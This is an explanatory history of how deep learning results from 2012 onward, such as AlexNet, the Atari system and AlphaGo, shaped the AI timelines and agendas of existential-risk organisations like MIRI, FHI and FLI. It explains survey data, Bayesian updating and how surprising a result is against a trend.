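# How deep learning milestones changed existential-risk researchers' AI forecasts and priorities, 2012–2022

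## Existential-risk organisations and their AI forecasts before deep learning

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The systematic study of these risks began with papers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote from 2002 on, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of his colleagues. In 2008 a book and a conference on global catastrophic risks brought an academic community together around the subject, in which AI was then one topic among several.

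Over the next decade, AI moved to the centre of existential-risk research. In the same years, deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, produced striking results in image recognition, the board game Go and language. Many existential-risk researchers took these results as signs that advanced AI might come sooner. It is harder to say how much the results contributed to the field's shift towards AI, partly because some of that shift happened before them.

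Researchers in the field use the term "AI timeline" for a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of advanced AI arrives. For example, a researcher might put the chance at 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. The level varies between forecasts, but a common one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can.

### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has worked on AI from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until 2006, the mission on its tax forms, reproduced in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*,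 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would not automatically follow human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to how to give a very capable AI goals that are good for people, a problem now called alignment. Because MIRI already worked on AI, a deep learning milestone could convince its staff that they had less time or should study a different kind of system, but it could not draw them to AI from another cause.

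The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 and which closed in April 2024, began turning towards AI before the first of the deep learning milestones in the autumn of 2012. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk whose chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is neither unbiased nor complete, but memory has probably distorted the dates of conferences and appointments less than the rest of it.

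Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012. The university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. They announced it that November, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to the *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* about nine months later. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI campaigns on dangerous technologies and makes grants. It held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. Volunteers ran it at first, and it became widely known through a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

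The funder Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, though documents from the period use the older name. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The field was tiny then. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early Open Philanthropy web page, put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, so a single large donor that changed its mind about AI could change the size of the whole field.

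These organisations shared both people and concerns. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI before he helped found CSER and FLI, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. If several of them changed their view of AI at about the same time, that is therefore weaker evidence than if unconnected organisations had done so.

### Neural networks, training and benchmarks

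A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a "weight", adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve, often one that turns negative sums into zero, to produce its output. If the input is a photograph, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the top layer holds a score for every possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry". A large network has millions or billions of weights, which determine what it does.

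Training is the search for good weights. The network starts with random weights, so its first answers are useless. For each example, the training program measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program goes through the whole collection of examples this way, usually many times. The amount of calculation this takes is the "compute" of the training run.

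A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems with each other and with last year's. They keep the test items out of the training data because a network could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. The benchmark for the first milestone came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to assign each new picture to one of a thousand categories.

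Many problems have no list of right answers to train on. In reinforcement learning, the program instead acts and receives a reward, such as +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In a game, the program can generate its own training data by playing against copies of itself. A language model is a network that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The same network can write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text.

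### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Open Philanthropy's early page took its figures on when advanced AI might arrive from a survey by two FHI researchers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent an online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided the term AGI, which they expected to put some people off, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never".

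| Group | Answers | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI, Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
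| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The answers in the second row pull the overall median considerably earlier, to 2040. People at AGI conferences, most of whom think the field should aim directly at general intelligence, gave 42% of the answers, and the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The averages are much later than the medians (2081 for the 50% date) because a few people chose very distant years. Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 respondents (16.5%) who answered "never" for the 90% date when calculating its median. Counting "never" as later than any year would push that median past 2075, to about the 60th percentile of the dates given.

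Selection bias is the bigger worry. The first two groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these groups answered at much higher rates than the other two. People who thought the whole idea confused had less reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They tried to check for this bias by pressing 28 non-respondents to answer, but got only three more replies, too few to show whether the sample was biased. They also conceded that they should have said what "most" professions meant, and described their aim as gauging perceptions, not producing well-founded predictions. The survey is useful as a record of what these communities believed, but it is a poor guide to when HLMI would arrive.

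The survey also falls slightly late for a baseline, since the first invitations went out some weeks after the 2012 ImageNet result. This seems to have made little difference. Older polls that Müller and Bostrom summarise gave similar dates. Participants in a 2011 conference at Oxford gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and a small group at a 2009 AGI conference gave 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The survey's answers about methods also gave no sign that neural networks, a respectable option in 2013, would soon take over the field. Asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, with as many choices as they liked, 39.6% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, which placed them behind cognitive science (47.9%) and two other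 approaches.

A less self-selected group could give very different forecasts. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

On average, the 2012–2013 respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (defined on the form as an existential catastrophe) at 18%, assuming HLMI exists. The average was 24% among the AGI conference-goers and 8% among the most cited authors.

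### Earlier periods of optimism

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined for Open Philanthropy the claim that AI researchers have always promised too much, which could be a reason to dismiss all of these dates. He read histories of the field and traced well-known predictions back to their sources. He was not a neutral party, since he had run MIRI from 2011 to 2015, and he presents his conclusions as impressions, but he quotes the evidence at length.

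In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive growth of science in 1978, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser puts the peak of this early hype between 1956 and 1973, but thinks later writers exaggerate it. The most notorious forecast, a human-level machine in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributed it to Minsky, who denied having said it. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

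After about 1973, few experts discussed anything like HLMI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The collection of published forecasts he used contains only three HLMI predictions from between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. He warns against relying on this collection, because about 70% of its forecasts come from three small sets of people, one of them a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists that included Yudkowsky.

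If Muehlhauser is right, there was only one clear episode of failed forecasts of human-level AI, not a new one every decade or two, as is often claimed. That weakens the case for automatically discounting every later forecast, but it doesn't show that the later forecasters knew any better. Muehlhauser asked himself whether he would have seen through the early hype. He guessed that with more than forty hours of study he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, but that with fewer than fifteen, spent mostly among the optimists, he might well have come to agree with them. He admits that hindsight makes this guess hard to trust.

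### The milestones

- Autumn 2012: a neural network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, wins the annual ImageNet contest in image recognition.
- December 2015: ResNet, a much deeper network from Microsoft, wins the same contest.
- January 2016: the London company DeepMind, which Google owns, announces that its program AlphaGo has beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.
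- May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none.
- October 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which trains only on games against itself.
- February 2019: the American company OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3.

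## How a new AI result changes a forecast and an agenda

A milestone can lead an organisation to focus more on AI by changing its staff's forecasts. They conclude from the result that AGI is probably closer than they had thought, so they change the organisation's agenda, meaning what it funds, researches or recommends. But people can also shorten their timelines without changing their work, or take up AI for reasons unrelated to timelines. Separate evidence is therefore needed that the result changed the forecast and that the forecast changed the agenda.

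### From result to forecast

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the revision that a result justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data".

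A hypothetical forecaster gives 20% to the view that AGI needs few further breakthroughs and 80% to the view that it needs many. A program then does something no program has done before. She thinks this had a 50% chance of happening if the "few" view is right and a 20% chance if the "many" view is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, so her odds on the "few" view rise from 0.25 to 0.625, and the probability she gives it rises from 20% to about 38%.

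Now suppose that progress had been heading that way for years, so that the result had a probability of 0.4 even on the "many" view. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and her credence rises only to about 24%. The program is just as impressive, but it would be less surprising to someone who held the rival view. If the result had a probability of 0.05 on both views, it would have astonished everybody, but she should not have changed her mind.

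To turn this credence into a timeline, suppose she puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60% if few breakthroughs are needed and 20% if many are. Her overall estimate was 28% before the result. It rises to 35% if the result was surprising on the rival view, and to 30% if the result was already expected from the trend.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. People who start with different credences can often still agree on the likelihoods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, for instance when they know how often an event occurs if the hypothesis is true. Doctors know roughly how often a test detects a disease, but nobody has comparable data on how often a strong Go program would exist by 2016 if AGI needed few breakthroughs. The 0.5 and the 0.2 are therefore judgements, and hindsight may strongly influence a judgement made after the result. A forecast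 written down beforehand is much better evidence of how surprised someone was.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a second result had the same likelihood ratio of 2.5, independently of the first, her credence would rise from 38% to 61%. But a second win by a similar program is hardly independent. Once the first has happened, the second might have a probability of 0.9 on the "few" view and 0.8 on the "many" view, which would raise her credence only to about 41%.

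### Measuring surprise against a trend

One way to measure how surprising a result is is to compare it with the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers did this for a range of technologies. For each new data point, they estimated the previous rate of progress, calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new point represented, and subtracted the years that had passed. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year when a new development raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units represents a hundred years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

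Identifying the previous trend is partly a matter of judgement. AI Impacts usually assumed a straight line or an exponential curve, and required at least two earlier data points. It did not treat one jump as the start of a faster trend, but generally did after two in a row. When the data were sparse or erratic, a new point could be decades ahead of the best guess without being very surprising, so the researchers reserved the label "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

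The choice of metric also affects how surprising a single result looks. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts put AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on how the error rate was transformed. Some metrics can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a program has to produce a five-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises in equal steps, from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the digits are independent, a researcher who counts only completely correct answers will see the score jump from 3% to 17% to 59%.

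*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the metric explains only some of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures.

More data only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. Three measures showed strong evidence of a recent speed-up. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Even for the other three, several curves predicted later data about equally well. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where AI companies had concentrated their efforts, so the speed-up may not extend to other abilities.

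A jump in performance can also come from a bigger budget. In March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that observers should adjust a result for hardware, data and effort before judging its significance. AlphaGo's largest version ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program he knew of, and its team was much larger. Small teams with small computers had set the earlier trend, so some improvement on it was to be expected once a rich company took up the problem.

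Whether to adjust for hardware depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. A result that came from extra hardware is weaker evidence of better algorithms than it looks, but it is directly relevant to how far existing methods can go with more hardware. Brundage himself took AlphaGo as a sign that deep reinforcement learning scales well.

For the same reason, the size of a discontinuity in years is not a likelihood ratio. A large jump is weak evidence for either of the forecaster's views if both allowed for it, while a result exactly on trend can be strong evidence against the "many" view if that view implied that the trend would soon stall.

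### A nearer date and fewer years remaining

When researchers say their timelines have shortened, they may mean they now expect AGI at an earlier date, or only that less time is left. Someone whose median forecast was 2040 in both 2012 and 2022 has not changed the date, but the wait has fallen from 28 years to 18.

A forecaster can change her mind about AGI even if her median date stays the same. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. Her median arrival date is then always about 23 years away: 2035 in 2012, and 2045 in 2022 if AGI has still not arrived. Over those ten years, her probability of AGI by 2040 falls from 57% to 42% simply because time has passed without it. To keep her median at 2035, she would have to raise her estimate of the yearly chance.

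Organisations that plan a fixed number of years ahead have the opposite problem. A test like Open Philanthropy's later one requires at least a 10% chance, within twenty years, of transformative AI (AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution). An organisation using such a test could come to meet it simply because the twenty-year window had moved forward, without changing its view of the likely date.

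### Revisions in a known direction

Suppose a forecaster is sure that next year's results will make her shorten her timeline. She should shorten it now. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called the principle behind this *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name: the average of the credences someone might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the credence held now. For a claim H and a possible result E:

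P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

In the first version of the invented example, the forecaster gave the result an overall probability of 26% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the result comes, her credence in the "few" view rises from 20% to 38.5%. If it doesn't, her credence falls to 13.5%. Weighted by 26% and 74%, these average to the 20% she started with. So a researcher who would shorten her timeline if a program succeeded has to lengthen it, at least a little, if the program fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later discussed how people who think about AI risk fall short of this standard.

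Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a forecaster can revise repeatedly in one direction without reasoning badly, contrary to a view he attributes to Yudkowsky. Her current forecast has to equal only the probability-weighted average of her possible later forecasts, so she can expect many small moves one way as long as a few larger moves the other way would balance them. In January 2022, for example, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour him more often than not. If good news would raise her forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the average stays at 60% when good news is twice as likely as bad. If Macron was going to win, she would probably make a series of small upward revisions, none of which would be a mistake.

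*The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (Fernandez, 2019) gives a related theorem that, on average, people should expect evidence to raise the probability they assign to whatever is true. In the invented example, if AGI does need few breakthroughs, the forecaster's credence in that view will average 26% after the next result, up from 20%. She can't plan for this rise because she doesn't know which view is true. If the "few" view turned out to be right, someone looking back would see that her credence in it had tended to rise, even if she had reasoned perfectly.

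But Lewis's argument most easily explains a steady rise in credence when the forecaster already thought the claim likely. Someone who starts at 20% should usually expect small moves down and occasional large moves up. A long series of small moves up should be uncommon, because credence that starts at 20% can reach 80% in at most one case in four. If it did so more often, the average would be higher than 20%. Such a series is some reason to suspect that the forecaster updated too slowly, but it may also mean that something she reasonably thought unlikely was true.

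Lewis says it takes a track record over many questions to tell whether a forecaster is slow to update or just unlucky. A slow forecaster's later predictions become increasingly underconfident, so events she puts at 70% might happen 85% of the time. The arrival of AGI is a single question that was still open during these milestones, and the researchers forecasting it were too closely connected for their forecasts to be independent tests.

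If other people eventually move towards someone's early forecast, that doesn't prove much either. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% each, while an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of them happen. On those nine, the crowd drifts towards her position and she seems to have been ahead of it, yet her overall score is worse than the crowd's because being wrong about the tenth at 99% lowers her score so much.

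### From forecast to agenda

Even when timelines shorten, what an organisation should do also depends on neglectedness (how little others are doing about the problem), tractability (how much extra work would help) and whether it can find people able to do the work. A simple rule, invented for illustration, is to score each of these three factors from 0 to 1, multiply the three scores together and by the probability of AGI within twenty years, and start work on AI if the product is at least 0.020.

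| Situation | AGI within 20 years | Neglectedness | Tractability | People | Product | Start work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.016 | No |
| AGI seems nearer | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.024 | Yes |
| AGI seems nearer, but other funders arrive | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.015 | No |
| Capable researchers become available | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.026 | Yes |
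| Researchers find useful problems to study | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.024 | Yes |

In the last two rows, the organisation changes its agenda even though its timeline hasn't moved. In the third, it keeps the same agenda despite a shorter timeline. Real decisions are messier because the scores affect each other and the bar depends on how good the alternatives are. For example, an organisation might turn to AI because it has run out of good pandemic projects.

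The table also shows why it is risky to attribute every agenda shift after a milestone to revised timelines. A striking result can make AGI seem nearer, but it can also give safety researchers a working system to experiment on, or persuade talented students to enter the field. Any of these effects could lead an organisation to change its agenda, and the change would look much the same from outside.

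If an organisation already has more than enough reason to work on AI risk, as MIRI did, a shorter timeline doesn't change its decision to do so, but it may change which problems the organisation chooses and how urgently it pursues them.

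## Image recognition, 2012 to 2015

The first deep learning milestone came in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in labelling photographs that began in 2010. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They gave each team about 1.2 million photographs from Flickr and search engines, with labels that online workers had checked. The teams trained their programs on these, then used them to label new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The contest had a thousand categories of object, including more than 120 kinds of dog, compared with twenty categories in an older contest.

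A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the official label. Each photograph had only one label but might show several things, so a program could guess both "dog" and "sofa" for a picture of a dog on a sofa and be counted correct whichever was the label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

### What AlexNet did differently

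The winning programs in 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Hand-designed rules turned patches of a picture into numerical descriptions of edges and textures, and a fairly simple program then learned to classify pictures from those descriptions. The Toronto team replaced both stages with a single network trained to label pictures directly from their pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes this network, which had 60 million weights and five convolutional layers followed by several other layers.

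In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different positions share the same weights. Training therefore has to find a good detector for a feature such as a diagonal edge only once, and the network can apply it everywhere. Depth also mattered, since the results got worse when the team removed any one of the convolutional layers, even though each held no more than 1% of the weights.

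Training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10^17 floating-point operations, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The team trained it in five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor of the time would have taken well over a month.

The convolutional network was an old idea, and a well-known example, LeNet, dates from 1998. AlexNet's advantage came mostly from training such a network on much more labelled data with much more computing power, though the team also used some new training techniques. The team thought faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the network further.

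### The error rates and the human comparison

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% | 46% |

Counting the team's entry with extra training data lowers AlexNet's figure to 15.3%. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, in which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks of up to 152 layers. Very deep networks are hard to train, so they had each group of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a completely new output.

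For a human comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people. The first practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set with an error of 5.1%, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same photographs. The second practised on only 100 and had an error of 12.0%. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five staff and friends tried the task without training. Their median error was 19%, and AlexNet was the first contest entrant to beat it.

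In early 2015 Microsoft announced an error of 4.94% and presented it as the first result better than a human's. The human figure of 5.1% came from one person who labelled 1,500 photographs. A different random choice of photographs could shift such a figure by about a percentage point either way, so a lead of 0.16 points was weak evidence that the system was better. ResNet's 3.6% was a clearer win, although the team combined the answers of several networks to get it, while the person worked alone. On 204 photographs that two people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. That figure overstates human accuracy, since in practice nobody would know which of the two to believe.

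The person and the program also made different mistakes. Over a third of the person's errors came from fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and about a quarter from not realising that the right category was on the list. So the 5.1% partly measures how well the person had memorised a thousand categories. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the person's errors. GoogLeNet also had trouble with photo filters, drawings and plush toys. A program with a lower error rate than the trained human was better at this test, but it might still be less reliable than people at recognising objects outside the test, and it might not understand what was going on in a picture.

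### How surprising AlexNet was

The arithmetic behind AI Impacts' three estimates of AlexNet's lead over the earlier trend is short enough to reconstruct from the winners' scores:

| Measure | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Second gain in years at the earlier rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
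| Photographs per mistake (1 / error rate) | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

The last column subtracts the one year that had passed. AI Impacts preferred the second and third measures because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the three measures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity.

The "trend" before AlexNet is the difference between two numbers, the winning error rates of 2010 and 2011. AI Impacts itself called the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about eight years ahead of the trend on the plain error rate, and if it had scored 24.6%, about one year ahead. The organisers also replaced 321 of the thousand categories in 2011, which may have made that year's small gain larger or smaller than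 it would have been with the same categories.

AlexNet's lead over its rivals is much more certain. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2% on the same photographs, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported an error of 18.9% on the 2010 test data, against 28.2% for that year's winner, so AlexNet did not owe its score to easier categories. An observer in late 2012 could be sure that a neural network had beaten every other method by a wide margin, but could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

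The next two contests largely settled that. The error fell by 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, on a dataset that had stopped changing, so AlexNet looks in retrospect like the start of a steeper trend. (Researchers later used ImageNet results to estimate how quickly algorithms become more efficient.) Vision researchers had adopted the method before these results came in. Most of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, and 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined. But they only had to decide which method was best for recognising images, while anyone revising an AI timeline also had to believe that the method would work on very different problems.

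### What existential-risk researchers wrote

In May 2013, about seven months after AlexNet's win, MIRI published Muehlhauser's long post *When Will AI Be Created?* He discussed expert surveys, hardware trends, computer chess and the difficulty of long-range forecasting. He did not mention ImageNet, image recognition, deep learning or neural networks, even in the footnotes. He listed eight developments that could speed up or slow down progress towards AI, including quantum computing, human enhancement and a breakthrough in cognitive neuroscience, but not a breakthrough in machine learning. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away.

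MIRI introduced the post in that month's newsletter as a survey of why the question is difficult, so Muehlhauser had no particular need to cover the latest results. Still, he discussed software progress at some length, and his examples of fast progress came from chess and mathematical optimisation.

The evidence about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is less direct. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online discussion of the book, covers a section of the first chapter on opinions about the future of machine intelligence and pairs it with Muehlhauser's post. In that section, Bostrom considered when human-level AI might arrive by looking at AI researchers' opinions, which he and Müller had surveyed. This is some evidence of how he forecast AI, but it does not establish what he thought of AlexNet.

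In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter lists "image classification", along with speech recognition and autonomous vehicles, among "remarkable successes in various component tasks", but does not mention ImageNet, deep learning or neural networks. FLI credited the successes to shared theoretical frameworks together with data and processing power, and described AI research as "progressing steadily".

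In its letter, FLI argued that AI was becoming valuable enough for small improvements to be worth large sums, which would attract more investment and increase AI's effect on society. This argument for more safety research didn't depend on AGI being close, and the letter gives no date for AGI. Vision results fitted the argument well as one of several commercially useful successes.

People close to the letter used stronger language elsewhere. Galef (2015) wrote of "rapid progress" in FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) called AI a "rapidly developing field" in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither phrase refers specifically to image recognition. The letter and both pieces came before Microsoft claimed to have beaten the human score, so the letter can't be evidence of how that result affected anyone.

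### The Atari system

In December 2013 DeepMind released a program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. The convolutional network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) took the last four screen images and estimated how many points would eventually follow each possible joystick action. The researchers said that breakthroughs in computer vision and speech recognition had motivated them to try deep learning in reinforcement learning.

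Their method, called Q-learning, rests on a simple relation between the value of an action now and the value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. The factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose an action earns one point, the network estimates the value of the best next action at 4, and γ is 0.9. The value of the first action should then be 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the network had estimated 4.0, training adjusts its weights to raise that estimate. Most estimates are very inaccurate at first, but as the program receives real rewards, its estimates for the actions leading up to them improve.

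Successive screens are so alike that training on them in order can be unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the most recent million frames of play and trained on random samples from them. The program began by choosing every action at random, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to one in ten so that it would keep trying new things.

The team used the same network design and settings for seven Atari games and gave the program no game-specific information. It beat all previous learning programs on six games and an expert human player on three. This was more general than AlexNet in one important way, since the same method learned quite different games, although the team trained a separate network for each one. Some other Atari games proved much harder, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

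Mnih and colleagues themselves described a precedent for caution. Some twenty years earlier, a neural network called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case. Success at seven games with one design was stronger evidence against that view than another success at a single game would have been.

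In a January 2016 Facebook post about AlphaGo, Yudkowsky described a single network architecture learning to play many old computer games as "a previous real sign" that the remaining time might be short. He did not mention image recognition. Because he wrote the post two years after the Atari paper and in response to a more dramatic result, it is weak evidence of how he reacted in 2013.

### Why the early reaction was weak

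Perhaps researchers didn't react to AlexNet because it looked narrow. It chose labels from a fixed list, and earlier successes on narrow tasks had misled people. In a footnote to his 2013 post, Muehlhauser recalled that Good had wrongly expected a chess program of grandmaster strength to bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". FLI's phrase "component tasks" fits this explanation. So does Yudkowsky's post, in which he dismissed self-driving cars and the defeat of the world chess champion as signs but accepted the Atari result. Although AlexNet's task was narrow, similar methods had also worked in speech recognition and video games by the end of 2013, so narrowness became a weaker reason not to react.

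Or these researchers may have expected AGI to arrive by another route. Muehlhauser wrote that for AI "you probably need fundamental mathematical insights", and compared predicting them to predicting when mathematicians would solve the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900. He thought whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, might be easier to forecast because it looked more like an engineering problem. Someone with this view would have had little reason to change their AGI forecast because an old type of network had improved with more data and faster chips. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had not singled out neural networks as the likely route either.

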